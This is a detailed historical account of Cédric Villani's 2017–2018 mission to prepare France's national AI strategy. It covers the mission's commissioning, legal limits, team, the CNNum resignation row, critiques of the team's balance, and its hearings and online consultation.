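# Cédric Villani's 2017–2018 mission on artificial intelligence: commission, team and consultation

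## How the government commissioned the mission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked the French mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani to lead an official mission to prepare a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The mission ran from September 2017 to March 2018. Villani worked with a small team, most of them staff of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), a government advisory body on digital policy, and they heard from several hundred people. Their report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (the French word *sens* means both "meaning" and "direction"), came out in March 2018 at the conference where President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy.

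Villani had been a politician for less than three months when the mission began. He had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010, and had run the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris, since 2009. In June 2017 voters in Essonne, south of Paris, elected him to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, as a deputy for Macron's party, La République en marche. He also became first vice-president of OPECST, the office in which deputies and senators assess scientific and technological choices for parliament. The biography at the back of Villani's report wrongly lists him as the office's president. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), the minutes of its meeting on 7 December 2017, lists Gérard Longuet, a senator and former defence minister, as president.

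AI was not Villani's field. He told his OPECST colleagues that some ten years earlier he had warned a close collaborator against moving into it because little was happening there, and that he had been completely wrong. By 2017 AI researchers were citing his work on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. While working on the AI mission, he was also leading a government mission on the teaching of mathematics with Charles Torossian, of the national education inspectorate.

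### The two reports of March 2017

Philippe's government already had two reports on AI, published six days apart in March 2017, in the last two months of François Hollande's presidency.

Axelle Lemaire, Hollande's secretary of state for digital affairs, had set up a government exercise called France IA, which ran from January to March. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that it had 17 working groups and made about sixty proposals, on matters such as AI education and an industrial strategy with ties to research, and that Hollande received the result on 21 March. Villani later said France IA had announced an investment of €1.5 billion over about ten years, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), the minutes of a session on 5 April 2018.

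The other came from parliament. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), written on behalf of OPECST, argued for AI that is controlled, useful and demystified. Claude de Ganay was a deputy and Dominique Gillot a senator, and Gillot said that neither was a scientist. They wanted to explain AI to the public and to their fellow members of parliament, and travelled to San Francisco to see how researchers worked at Google, Facebook and Apple.

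Six months later Philippe commissioned a third report, partly because France IA had gone to a president who was about to leave office. Villani gave OPECST other reasons in December. He said France IA had marked the awakening of French politicians to AI, later than in some countries but earlier than in several European neighbours. It had been written very fast but had still done excellent work in preparing the way and mapping the field. The OPECST report had helped him frame his own. He now wanted to update the diagnosis, examine further the questions his predecessors had identified and, above all, propose actions. The situation had also changed since de Ganay and Gillot wrote about "potential" Chinese giants, which Villani said had arrived by December.

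France IA had contained some sixty proposals, but Villani thought the main question was still unanswered: how to get from the present situation to the one the country wanted. He had an interest in setting his mission apart, but this was a fair way to distinguish a strategy from a list of proposals.

### The launch of 8 September 2017

The day before the launch, the prime minister's office sent the press a programme (Hôtel de Matignon, 2017). Philippe would give a speech on the afternoon of Friday 8 September in the former church of Saint-Martin-des-Champs, at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, an engineering school and museum of technology in Paris. He would also hand Villani his mission letter, which sets a mission's aims, scope and deadline, and take questions from journalists. Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs, and Frédérique Vidal, the minister for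 higher education, research and innovation, would accompany him.

The division of labour between Mahjoubi and Villani was not entirely clear at the launch. According to Matignon's note, Philippe asked Mahjoubi to begin foresight work on new technological frontiers, so that France would have an ambitious AI strategy by the end of 2017. Villani was to lay the foundations "within this framework". Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Philippe had entrusted the strategy to both men. Only Villani's name appeared on the cover of the final report, and in his foreword he thanked Mahjoubi for his full support with the "initial directions". So Mahjoubi helped to set the direction at the start, and Villani then ran the mission. In the press accounts, Vidal's only part in the launch was to stand beside the prime minister, although her ministry was responsible for research policy.

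Philippe gave roughly equal attention to AI's economic potential and its risks. He called the stakes "considerable", and the newspaper gave an estimate of €5 to €10 billion for the market in the near future. He said AI would destroy some occupations and change how people work and train, and that the country needed to know how to prevent interference such as hacking. He also asked at what point an AI becomes "autonomous, living", a question that had little to do with the systems of 2017. Among France's strengths he listed 270 growing start-ups, 5,300 specialist researchers and large firms such as Thales and Sanofi. He promised that the strategy would include health. Villani was to hold about 200 hearings.

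Mahjoubi had described the purpose a little differently in an interview with the Sunday newspaper *Journal du Dimanche*, quoted by *Le Quotidien du Médecin*. He said the mission would propose a strategy for the coming years and work out whether France should hold a national debate on AI, and on which subjects. Depriving the French of that reflection, he said, would be "a denial of democracy".

Villani summarised the mission letter for OPECST three months later. Philippe, he said, had asked for a strategy with political, economic, administrative, legal, cultural and educational strands, and had given it two broad aims:

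- France and Europe should become as competitive in AI as they could, by building on their strengths and making up for their weaknesses.
- AI should benefit the whole of society and serve ends that people consider just and fair, instead of deepening inequality, which Villani called a classic risk of any great wave of innovation.

These are Villani's words, not Philippe's, and he may have stated the second aim more sharply than Philippe did, though it agrees with what Mahjoubi had told the press. Villani also mentions Europe, whereas Matignon's note had promised a strategy for France. He understood his commission as French and European from the outset, and the report's subtitle calls for a strategy that is both.

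### From four months to six

Matignon wanted the strategy by the end of 2017, less than four months after the launch, but none appeared that year. Le Quotidien du Médecin described a three-month mission. When Villani presented the finished report to OPECST in April 2018, he said the mission was originally meant to last four months. These figures may not conflict, since a three-month inquiry would have left the government a few weeks to write its strategy before the new year.

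Villani said the team had extended the mission from four months to six because the subject was complex. They probably decided this in the autumn. On 7 December, three months in, he told OPECST that the mission was about halfway through, so he must already have expected it to run until March. He said the extra time had also let the team work "fairly closely" with the government on the same questions before the president presented the national strategy.

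Six months was also the longest that the law allowed a deputy to combine a temporary government mission with a seat in parliament, under article LO 144 of the electoral code, which the Sénat's *Tableau comparatif* reproduces. Such missions are an exception to a rule, introduced with the French constitution of 1958, that members of parliament may not hold unelected public posts. The government first names the member in a decree that cites the article, then sends a mission letter defining the task, according to a ministerial answer that the Assemblée nationale published. Since 2013 the law has forbidden any payment for the work. Members on a mission may have a colleague cast their vote.

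Going over the limit has a drastic consequence. If the government prolongs a mission beyond six months, the member's mandate ends, as a committee report from the Sénat explains, and the substitute who stood on the same ticket takes the seat without a by-election. (Some senators later tried to stop this automatic succession, with the Sénat's *Proposition de loi organique relative au cumul d'une mission temporaire*.)

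The title page of Villani's report labels the work a "parliamentary mission" and dates it from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, exactly six months. The extension therefore gave the mission the maximum time available to a sitting deputy. The public presentation took place three weeks after the mission officially ended.

### A deputy working for the prime minister

The government commissions a "parliamentary mission", despite the name. It chooses the member of parliament, sets the question and receives the answer. This practice nearly ended in the summer of 2017. Senators had already proposed abolishing it in the 2015–2016 session, and the Senate voted to do so during the debate on Macron's first laws on ethics in public life, as the Revue Politique et Parlementaire recorded.

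Deputies in the lower house adopted the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 349* (2017), dated 21 July, in which Philippe's government proposed deleting the Senate's ban. The government argued that the general interest often justifies involving members of parliament in work at its request, frequently before a bill exists, alongside civil servants, inspectors and judges of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Several groups of deputies had tabled the same deletion. Warsmann, Zumkeller and colleagues (2017), in *Amendement n° 166*, also valued the chance to involve deputies and senators early. Their explanation begins by stating that the government does not favour abolition, which is odd in a text by deputies; they had perhaps borrowed a ministry's draft. Hetzel, Huyghe and colleagues thought that abolition would weaken parliamentary prerogatives even further. The Journal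 officiel de la République française's *Décret du 4 décembre 2024 chargeant une députée d'une mission temporaire* (2024) later gave one of their co-signatories, Véronique Louwagie, a mission of this kind, on administrative simplification.

Seven weeks after the date on the government's amendment, Philippe handed Villani his letter.

In a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy objected to giving members of parliament government missions. The deputy argued that members already have enough to do in representing voters, passing laws and checking the executive. More seriously, the deputy argued, a mission makes a member the government's "collaborator" (in French the word also means an aide or member of staff), which inverts the normal order between the legislature and the executive. Diard (2017), in *Amendement n° 219*, made a similar appeal to the separation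 of powers, arguing that deputies should choose between their seat and a government mission. But Diard thought the clause permitted these missions when it actually banned them, so his amendment helped to preserve the practice he opposed.

None of these critics had Villani in mind, but his case was in one respect more delicate than usual. He belonged to the governing majority and was advising the head of the government, while also serving as the second-ranking member of the body that gives parliament its own scientific advice.

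Longuet, who presided over OPECST, told the office in December 2017 that parliament was lucky to have Villani connecting the government's search for a national strategy with the office's collective work of informing members. When the report was finished, he said the commission proved that "balanced relations between the executive and the legislature" could draw on the knowledge and experience of both. He thanked the voters of Essonne for electing Villani and saw the mission as a demonstration of parliament's usefulness.

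France has no chief scientific adviser, but a scientist who already sat in parliament could advise the government quickly. At the December meeting, which Quebec's chief scientist Rémi Quirion attended, Villani complained that the council meant to advise the prime minister on research had not, he thought, met for two years. Gillot, who admitted to early doubts about Villani's move into politics, now attacked the French habit of treating any researcher who advises politicians as suspect. The arrangement also benefited parliament, because Villani presented his provisional findings to OPECST at the halfway point, took questions, and ran workshops for deputies and senators, which an ordinary government consultant would not have done.

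But Longuet was answering a question about competence, and the objection is about distance from the government. The evidence suggests that Villani worked closely with it. He wrote in his foreword that the purpose of the report was to advise the government, "with action and efficiency" in view. He had taken his first directions with a minister's support, and he welcomed the extension partly because it let the team prepare the ground with the government. The team still criticised the French state in the introduction for relying on American technology, citing an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry, signed under Hollande, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from the data-analysis company Palantir. But the mission existed to help make Philippe's policy, so the report was not an outside audit of it.

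At the April 2018 session, de Ganay asked whether OPECST, parliament's scientific office, should follow how the government carried out the strategy, and in particular whether the money arrived. Villani agreed at once, saying that evaluating research policy was one of the office's tasks and that the new AI institutes would certainly come back before it. Villani was the office's first vice-president, so it would be judging a policy he had helped to design. Neither he nor Longuet raised this difficulty. When the government's national coordinator for AI later appeared before the office, Villani introduced the subject and described his own mission as a "prelude" to the president's announcement (OPECST, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*).

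## Who was on the team

Villani began by consulting AI specialists. In his foreword to the report by Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018), he thanks them for helping with the first directions, beginning with Yann Ollivier, a former collaborator. Ollivier worked for the CNRS, France's main public research organisation, and had spent time in TAO, a machine-learning team at Inria, the national research institute for computer science. Marc Schoenauer, who co-founded TAO, recalled this in a career interview, Inria Alumni's *Marc Schoenauer* (2026). Schoenauer became the senior scientist on Villani's team. Ollivier may well have suggested him, though Schoenauer says only that Villani co-opted him.

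With this advice and help from state institutions, Villani put together what he called the kind of team one dreams of. Its six named members came from Inria, the CNNum and the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the defence procurement agency.

| Member | Post in 2017 | Training | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Schoenauer | Research director, Inria | École normale supérieure; applied mathematics | AI research since the late 1980s |
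| Yann Bonnet | Secretary general, CNNum | Engineering | Ran the national consultation of 2014 that led to a law on digital rights and services |
| Charly Berthet | Head of legal and institutional affairs, CNNum | Law | Regulation, data protection and civil liberties; consultant to the foreign ministry |
| Anne-Charlotte Cornut | Rapporteur (researcher and drafter), CNNum | Sciences Po and the business school HEC | Digital technology in small firms and universities; earlier, a marketing company |
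| François Levin | Head of economic and social affairs, CNNum | Philosophy and public administration | Work, training, culture and copyright |
| Bertrand Rondepierre | Armaments engineer, DGA | École polytechnique, Télécom ParisTech and a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning | Design of digital and AI projects for the armed forces |

Schoenauer was the only one of the six who had spent a career in AI. He worked for the CNRS for twenty years before joining Inria in 2001, and specialised in evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by varying and selecting candidates, roughly as natural selection does. In 2003 he and his partner, Michèle Sebag, founded the TAO team to combine machine learning with optimisation, which few people were doing then. The team built MoGo, a program that played the board game Go some years before DeepMind's AlphaGo. He was also president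 of the French AI association, AFIA, from 2002 to 2004.

### Who wrote what

The title page lists the team together, and the table of contents assigns no chapter to anyone. Schoenauer's interview doesn't settle the matter. He praises Villani's memory and his ability to synthesise information, and says the others' different points of view enriched the work, but he doesn't divide up the drafting. (He was looking back eight years, and he dates the report to March 2019, a year late.)

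In its activity report for 2018, the Conseil national du numérique (2019) described Villani's report as co-written by the council's own secretariat. The activity report also summarises the proposals in the first person ("our mission recommends").

The members' backgrounds suggest who may have worked on which parts of the report. Schoenauer was probably the source for the chapter on research, Rondepierre for the study of defence and Levin for the chapter on work. Berthet's experience fits the passages on data law and ethics. Cornut knew both small firms and universities, so she could have worked on the economic chapter or the training proposals. Bonnet ran the secretariat and probably much of the mission's daily business. But the six worked together for six months, so they presumably rewrote one another's drafts.

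### Six people or seven

Villani gave two figures for the size of his team. In the foreword he wrote that seven people worked full time, but in April 2018 he told OPECST that six had produced the report. The seventh is almost certainly Stella Biabiany-Rosier, assistant to the CNNum's secretariat. Her biography follows those of the six members at the back of the report, and the CNNum counted her among the five staff it lent in autumn 2017. Adding Schoenauer and Rondepierre to those five makes seven. Villani was describing the team's expertise to parliament, which would explain why he left her out. He can hardly have counted himself as full time, since he was also a member of parliament and had a second mission to run.

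The title page also lists ten people as supporting the mission. One of them, Biabiany-Rosier, appears twice in the report, so the full team was sixteen people besides Villani.

Seven of these ten worked for the CNNum: Biabiany-Rosier, the deputy secretary general Jan Krewer, and five rapporteurs (Ruben Narzul, Lofred Madzou, Marylou Le Roy, Judith Herzog and Camille Hartmann). Together with Bonnet, Berthet, Cornut and Levin they make eleven, the size of the whole secretariat according to the activity report for 2017 by the Conseil national du numérique (2018). So everyone still working there at the start of 2018 is named on the title page of Villani's report. Not all of them worked on AI throughout. The council said it lent five people in 2017 and five more in 2018, and Narzul, the eleventh, represented it on a tour of start-ups that Mahjoubi led from October to February. The other three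 supporters, Candice Foehrenbach, Zineb Ghafoor and Anne-Lise Meurier, are not on the council's staff list for 2017.

### How the council's staff came to carry the mission

The Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) recorded that the government asked for its help. The government had good reason to ask, since the council had already studied the economic and social effects of AI for France IA, an exercise held in early 2017. It did that work with France Stratégie, the government's policy-analysis body. Mahjoubi also knew the council well because he had chaired it from February 2016 until January 2017, when he left to join Macron's campaign.

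The secretariat's usual work was also similar to what Villani needed. Its staff prepared subjects, arranged meetings, took minutes and drafted reports. They had recently helped the council hold about a hundred hearings on whether online platforms treat their users fairly. Recruiting such a group from scratch would have taken a deputy months.

Besides its secretariat, the CNNum had thirty unpaid, government-appointed members from business, universities and civil society. Members normally led each inquiry, and the full council debated the result and voted on it. Villani used the secretariat's staff but did not follow this procedure. He led the inquiry himself, and when he submitted the report in March 2018, the council had no appointed members to vote on it.

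### The resignations of December 2017

The council's last two vice-presidents, who had run it since Mahjoubi left, resigned on 4 October, less than a month into Villani's mission. On 11 December the government appointed thirty new members, with Marie Ekeland, a start-up investor, as president.

One of them was Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and anti-racism campaigner who had described France as institutionally racist and defended Muslim women's right to wear the veil. Politicians on the right objected at once. Les Républicains, the main conservative party, wrote an open letter to the government, and some Socialists and the former prime minister Manuel Valls also wanted her removed, according to Mediapart's *France's digital affairs advisory agency members resign in race row*. Les Républicains also attacked the appointment of the rapper Axiom because of his lyrics. Within days, Mahjoubi asked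 for a new list of names, according to the BBC's *Row over French anti-racist lands minister in mess* (2017).

Ekeland resigned on Tuesday 19 December, eight days after her appointment. *Sacking of black journalist sparks race row in France* (2017), an agency report published in The Local two days later, says that all but four of the council's thirty members had left. Ekeland asked at what point the country had stopped wanting to hear "dissident voices". In an interview quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Marie Ekeland claque la porte du Conseil national du numérique* (2017), Mahjoubi replied that the council should be close to the government to guide it and was "not a force of opposition". That was an awkward position for a body described as independent in its founding texts, whose staff were then writing a national strategy for the same government.

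The row seems to have done the mission little practical harm. Villani had presented his interim findings on 7 December, before the new members took office, and the staff kept their jobs when the members left. The BBC and The Local did not connect the affair with his mission. The government had promised a new list for early 2018 but appointed nobody until the end of May, so the secretariat had no members to serve throughout the drafting period. This may be why it could lend Villani five more people in 2018. The council gave no reason for the extra staff, and a team with a long report to finish by March would have wanted them anyway.

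The mission also stayed in touch with the people who resigned or had just been replaced. The report lists Sebag, the AI entrepreneur Rand Hindi and the law professor Célia Zolynski, all appointed on 11 December, among the people who gave evidence, and Ekeland among those who sent written contributions.

### The argument over the team's balance

Villani thought the team's mixture of disciplines had been fundamental. He told OPECST that it brought together engineering, applied industrial research, law and the social sciences, and that the future of AI would need the same combination. Part of his argument was that AI raises questions about jobs and rights that a group of computer scientists would not be equipped to answer. Schoenauer also valued the mixture, and added half-jokingly that although Villani sat with Macron's party, the team was "undoubtedly left-leaning".

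Olivier Ezratty, who writes about technology and innovation, blamed the team for much of what he disliked in the report in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a long post on his blog Opinions Libres. He called it a team of quality and admired the report's introduction, but he thought the report showed little understanding of how French companies could lead a world market. By his count, 113 of its 135 proposals concerned using or selling AI inside France. He wrote that some entrepreneurs who had given evidence found none of their input in the report, while researchers had visibly done better. This did not surprise him, because the team had two researchers (Villani and Schoenauer), a defence engineer and five CNNum staff, who he said were available because they had little else to do.

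He was unfair about the last point, at least for 2017, because that autumn the secretariat was also running a public consultation on platforms and helping with Mahjoubi's tour of start-ups. His remark fits the first months of 2018 better.

He was right that nobody on the team spoke for industry, and that is a weakness in a strategy meant to make France competitive. Cornut had worked for a marketing company and Schoenauer had signed research contracts with firms, but none of the six came from a company that made or sold AI. Firms such as Thales, Airbus, IBM and Orange could make their case to the mission, but they had no representative on the team that decided what to keep.

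Only two of the eight team members Ezratty counted were researchers, and the four CNNum members had worked on data protection, employment, copyright and small firms, so the presence of researchers doesn't mean that they tilted the report towards researchers. One would expect such a team to produce a report strong on ethics and regulation, and Ezratty did complain that ethics was its main theme. The economic chapter is also much longer than the one on research, at 48 pages against 28, though he would answer that its length was not the problem.

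People don't always argue for their own profession, either. Ezratty himself quotes Antoine Petit, a computer scientist and head of the CNRS, who warned at the March 2018 conference that France should not become the specialist in ethics while the Chinese and Americans became the specialists in business. Petit was one of the thirty people appointed to the CNNum in December.

Schoenauer's recollections suggest another explanation for the thin industrial policy. He told Inria Alumni that the ecology ministry sent a close-knit and highly motivated team and that the gendarmerie had prepared flawlessly, but that the mission met only one person from the economy minister's private office. This adviser, he said, cared about job losses only if they came fast enough to cause unrest. Officials from the economy ministry's Treasury and enterprise departments did give evidence. But if its political leaders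 took little interest, the team had a weak partner on industrial policy, the subject Ezratty found neglected. The list of members isn't enough to settle the question, which would require comparing what researchers and companies asked for with what remained in each draft.

In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a commission of fifteen experts on AI, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive. The commission reported in March 2024, and its members included Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, which he heads, Yann LeCun of Meta and Luc Julia of Renault. LeCun and Julia had taken part in Villani's mission only as witnesses. Including industry executives addressed Ezratty's complaint, but it also let them advise the state on how to support their own sector, a conflict of interest that Villani's team of public employees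 largely avoided.

### What became of the members and the council

Several members continued to work in or near AI policy. According to a biography published by Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026), Bonnet left the CNNum in 2018, served as chief of staff at ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, until 2021, and sat on the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI. Rondepierre had moved to Google by June 2019 and returned to defence in 2024 as head of the armed forces ministry's new AI agency.

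The mission changed the rest of Schoenauer's career. He said it made him "extremely visible", and Inria began sending him to represent it in France and in Europe. He became the institute's deputy scientific director for AI, coordinated a European network on AI, data and robotics from 2022 to 2025, and helped to steer France's national AI research programme. These duties left him too little time to read the literature in his own field, so he relied on his doctoral students for it. The team had favoured letting public researchers work part-time for private technology companies, but he came to doubt this kind of measure because the constraints proved untenable.

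The CNNum got new members in May 2018. Its president was Salwa Toko, founder of an association that brings girls into technology, and its vice-president was Gilles Babinet, who later sat on the 2024 commission. In 2025 the government replaced the council with a Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Bouverot co-chairs it with Guillaume Poupard, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*. The new body still operates under the decree of 8 December 2017, which the government amended in September 2025, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*. That decree came out three days before the appointments that emptied the old council.

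## How the mission gathered evidence: hearings, visits and the online consultation

Philippe planned about 200 hearings when he launched the mission. By 7 December 2017, about halfway through, the team had heard some 250 people, as Villani told OPECST. About 600 were "in the loop", either because the mission had approached them or because they had come forward themselves. Many sessions were still to come. Olivier Ezratty, the technology writer who disliked the team's make-up, gave a final figure of 420 in his post on Opinions Libres. That agrees well with the list of people heard at the back of the report by Villani and colleagues, which has 416 entries if one ignores a second line for the mathematician Yves Laszlo. (One entry is a whole working group of the Academy of Medicine, so the number of people was a little higher.)

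### Round tables

The mission usually met its guests in groups, so it probably held far fewer than 200 separate sessions, if that is what Philippe meant. Villani said most hearings were round tables with organised debates, some built around a theme and others around a type of participant. Ezratty described groups of 5 to 20 people who met the team for about two hours and had 5 to 10 minutes each to speak and discuss. He wrote that Villani took careful notes and asked good questions. Ezratty's name isn't on the list, so he may have heard these details from people who attended, but his description fits Villani's account.

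If every guest had attended one such session, the mission would have held somewhere between 20 and 85 of them. The size of the group greatly affected how much time was left for debate. In a 120-minute session, twenty guests speaking for just five minutes each would leave 20 minutes for debate, while five guests speaking for ten minutes each would leave 70.

The list gives names and affiliations, without dates, groupings or minutes, so it doesn't show which guests had the longer discussions. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was more open that autumn. It reported that its working groups on parliamentary reform held every hearing in public, broadcast them online and published written minutes. Parliament's rule on public proceedings did not apply to a mission for the government. Privacy may have helped Villani, since companies and army officers tend to speak more freely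 without a camera in the room, but it also means outsiders can see who spoke to the mission and not what they asked for.

### The people on the list

Sorting the entries by affiliation gives the following picture, although some people could fit under more than one heading.

| Affiliation | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 144 | Orange, Google, Airbus, the chip designer Kalray |
| Research and education in France | 94 | Inria, CNRS, École polytechnique |
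| Administration, parliament and public bodies, including the EU and OECD | 94 | Treasury, gendarmerie, European Commission |
| Civil society and individuals | 38 | La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International |
| Trade and professional associations | 33 | Insurance and banking federations |
| Unions and employers' organisations | 8 | CGT, CFE-CGC, MEDEF |
| Foreign universities | 5 | Berkeley, Harvard, McGill |

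Companies and trade associations together supplied more than two-fifths of the entries and more witnesses than any other group, though industry had no representative on the team. Orange, the former state telephone company, had six witnesses. Google, IBM and Facebook had three each, and Facebook's included Yann LeCun, the French researcher who had founded its AI laboratory. The mission also heard Tom Gruber of Apple and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn.

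Trade unions had fewer witnesses than Orange. The CGT, one of the largest union confederations, had three people on the list, and the CFE-CGC, which represents managers and technicians, had two. The CFDT and Force ouvrière, also among the largest, are not listed. Their absence is odd because one of the report's six parts deals with work and employment, and it recommends bringing digital change fully into negotiations between employers and unions. The mission may have invited them without success. A movement that campaigns for a basic income had three witnesses, as many as the CGT or MEDEF, the main employers' federation.

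The team listened to people who distrusted the state or the technology industry. Three witnesses came from La Quadrature du Net, which defends civil liberties online, one of them under the pseudonym Okhin, and another came from Amnesty International. The witness list also includes the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who wrote about technology's effects on attention and work; the chief rabbi of France, Haïm Korsia; and Yves Cochet, a former environment minister. Witnesses from the state included army staff officers, several gendarmes and six people from the authority that supervises banks and insurers.

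All five entries from foreign universities are North American. The best known is Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who had warned about losing control of advanced systems. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School and Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, are also listed. The list has three people from the European Commission but nobody from a German or British university, which is limited representation for a strategy meant to be European.

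Dominique Gillot, co-author of parliament's earlier report on AI, attended one hearing as an observer. Villani told OPECST in December that the mission would soon question her formally, to check its results against hers. The list of people heard includes her but not her co-author, Claude de Ganay. At the same meeting Gillot, who by then chaired the national advisory council on disability, asked for disabled people to have a visible place in the strategy, arguing that users with extreme needs drive improvements for everyone. Villani agreed and gave the example of the remote control, which he said was first designed for people with paralysis.

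The mission also heard from science-fiction writers. Villani had complained to OPECST that the public's idea of AI came from a few old stories, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix*, and that new ones were needed. Anne-Caroline Paucot gave evidence, Olivier Paquet sent a written contribution, and both let the team print some of their short stories in the report.

### Papers and journeys

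A second list in the report names those who contributed in writing. It has 118 lines but fewer contributors, because two people appear twice and three lines belong to AlgoTransparency, a group that studied how recommendation algorithms choose what people see. The contributors included institutions, such as Inria, the Île-de-France region, IBM, McKinsey and the CGT's branch for engineers and managers, and individuals, such as the sociologist Dominique Cardon and Sébastien Soriano, who headed the telecommunications regulator.

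More than twenty people appear on both lists. They spoke for five or ten minutes at a round table and also submitted papers, which could include detail that a short statement had to leave out. But the report does not reproduce these papers, so their influence is as hard to trace as that of the hearings.

The team also relied on other people's inquiries. In his foreword, Villani praised the work of the employment advisory council and of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on the ethics of algorithms. The CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand* (2017) came out of a wide public debate that the authority launched that year. The CNIL's chair, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, presented it on 15 December with Mahjoubi and Villani attending, and also gave evidence to the mission. The ethics part of Villani's report has a section with a very similar title, "Comment garder la main ?" ("how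 to keep the upper hand").

In his foreword, Villani listed visits to ten foreign cities: Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, Regensburg, London, Zurich, Bologna, Lisbon, Tel Aviv and Haifa. The visits covered eight countries in six months, and he called them "as brief as they were intense". In France, the team spent several days at The Camp, an innovation centre near Aix-en-Provence.

Villani described his visit to Israel more fully than any other. He went there in December for a conference on AI and health, and told OPECST in April 2018 that the country was probably the world leader in that field. Its medical databases were smaller than those a large centralised country like France could hope for, but Israel had a tradition of building them, its health insurance funds played a large part, and businesses and scientists formed what he called bold partnerships. The comparison was useful for France,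 whose large databases were not linked to one another.

He said much less about what he learned elsewhere. Some of the Californians on the list of people heard may have met the team in Palo Alto, but the list does not separate meetings abroad from hearings in France. It also omits Ran Balicer, an Israeli specialist in AI and medicine whom the organisers invited to the March conference, so it may not include everyone the team met abroad.

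### Too many short statements?

Ezratty thought the mission had sacrificed quality for quantity. He wrote that such missions question many people who know little about AI in practice and defend their own interests: researchers ask for research, lawyers want to change the law, and supporters of open-source software promote open-source software. He added that few of the guests had an overall view, and some spoke up much more than others. He compared the outcome to a badly trained machine-learning system that settles on a bland average, and called the report a "cahier de doléances", the term for the lists of grievances the French drew up for the king in 1789.

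Two of his examples can be checked against the lists, and they lead to different conclusions. He complained that the report ignored French makers of electronic components, naming STMicroelectronics and Kalray among others. Each of these companies had two people on the list of witnesses. If they talked about their industry, as one would expect, the team heard them and then left the subject out, which supports his complaint. He also complained that the transport chapter did not mention Valeo, Transdev, Keolis or Navya, four French companies involved in vehicles or public transport. None of them appears on either list. In that case the mission had heard too few people from the industry, and fewer hearings would hardly have helped.

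Villani told OPECST in December that AI was a very mixed collection of techniques with possible uses in every field. At first, he said, everyone at the hearings seemed to be talking about the same things, such as data, infrastructure and regulation. Once the discussion went deeper, lawyers turned out to have different problems from doctors or soldiers. Each profession would have to adapt the tools to its own work, he argued, so the team needed to hear from each.

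His best example came from a round table on health. Representatives of AP-HP, the public hospital group in Paris, explained why their data platform had taken years to build. They had negotiated the legal conditions with the CNIL and solved technical problems of storage and security. Then they had to settle among themselves who could see the data and who would approve each use. A committee of AI specialists would probably have foreseen the technical problems, but perhaps not the internal ones.

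The finding that Villani called the hardest is weaker evidence that the mission consulted widely, because he could have learned it from a dozen researchers. He had always assumed that researchers who left public laboratories for companies gave up freedom in return for money. Those who had gone to Google and Facebook told him they had more freedom there. They could run enormous calculations without long procedures, buy small equipment with a company card, and avoid endless grant applications. He called this "the world upside down", and it clearly shaped his thinking about research policy.

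Ten minutes is enough for a hospital to explain what held up its project, but not to test a company's claim that it could lead a world market, which takes figures, competitors and a long argument. The mission needed both kinds of evidence, and Ezratty seems to have been right that the round tables favoured the first. The written papers may have made up some of the difference.

In the same months, start-ups could also reach the government through Mahjoubi's tour. It collected more than 1,300 answers to an online survey and included meetings with more than 300 people, according to the Conseil national du numérique. Its subject was narrower than Villani's, and its proposals were to feed into other government plans and bills.

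### The online consultation

Any interested citizen could contribute to the mission through an online platform. The association Parlement et Citoyens hosted it and built it in what Villani's foreword calls record time. On 7 December, when Villani told OPECST that the platform had opened "very recently", the team had already heard more than half its witnesses and was presenting provisional findings. Citizens could still suggest additions or raise objections, but they had little chance to influence which questions the mission asked.

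Villani said he wanted the platform to make citizens more aware of how important the choices under discussion were, and to collect useful information and suggestions. In his view, even if only 10% of the contributions raised interesting questions or proposals, that could matter a great deal. He treated the consultation as a search for ideas rather than a poll, so a good suggestion counted however few people supported it.

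The size of the online consultation remains unclear. In his foreword, Villani thanks "thousands" of citizens for their contributions but gives no more exact figure. The council's activity report for 2017 gives the month of the launch and the name of the host. Neither document gives the questions, the closing date, or the number of proposals and votes. The mission's report lists the people heard and the written contributors but has no section on the results of the consultation, so a reader cannot work out what share of the contributions was useful.

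The council's secretariat had just run its own consultation on online platforms, from 10 October to 26 November, so lack of experience doesn't explain this. For that consultation, it had prepared background papers and videos for participants and organised public debates. But the staff had little time between the two exercises and had a report to write during the second.

That same autumn, the Assemblée nationale held a consultation on digital democracy that drew several thousand contributions. It may have been about the same size as the AI consultation, but it was much better documented. Open Source Politics' *Rapport de synthèse de la consultation Démocratie numérique* (2017), by a company that runs such exercises, explained how the company had processed and selected the proposals, counted keywords by theme and discussed fifteen ideas in detail, including a weekly citizens' question to the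 government and making online consultation a regular practice. A similar document for the AI consultation would have shown what the public had added to Villani's report.

Later French consultations on AI were larger, or at least have published figures. In 2025 Inria, La Poste and other organisations asked the public how AI could improve French people's lives while limiting the risks. The consultation had drawn 33,922 participants, 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes when it closed on 5 October, according to the results page, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques* (2025). At most one participant in 33 can have written a proposal, and the rest mainly voted on other people's. The "thousands of citizens" in 2018 could likewise have contributed thousands of written ideas, or a few hundred ideas and many votes.

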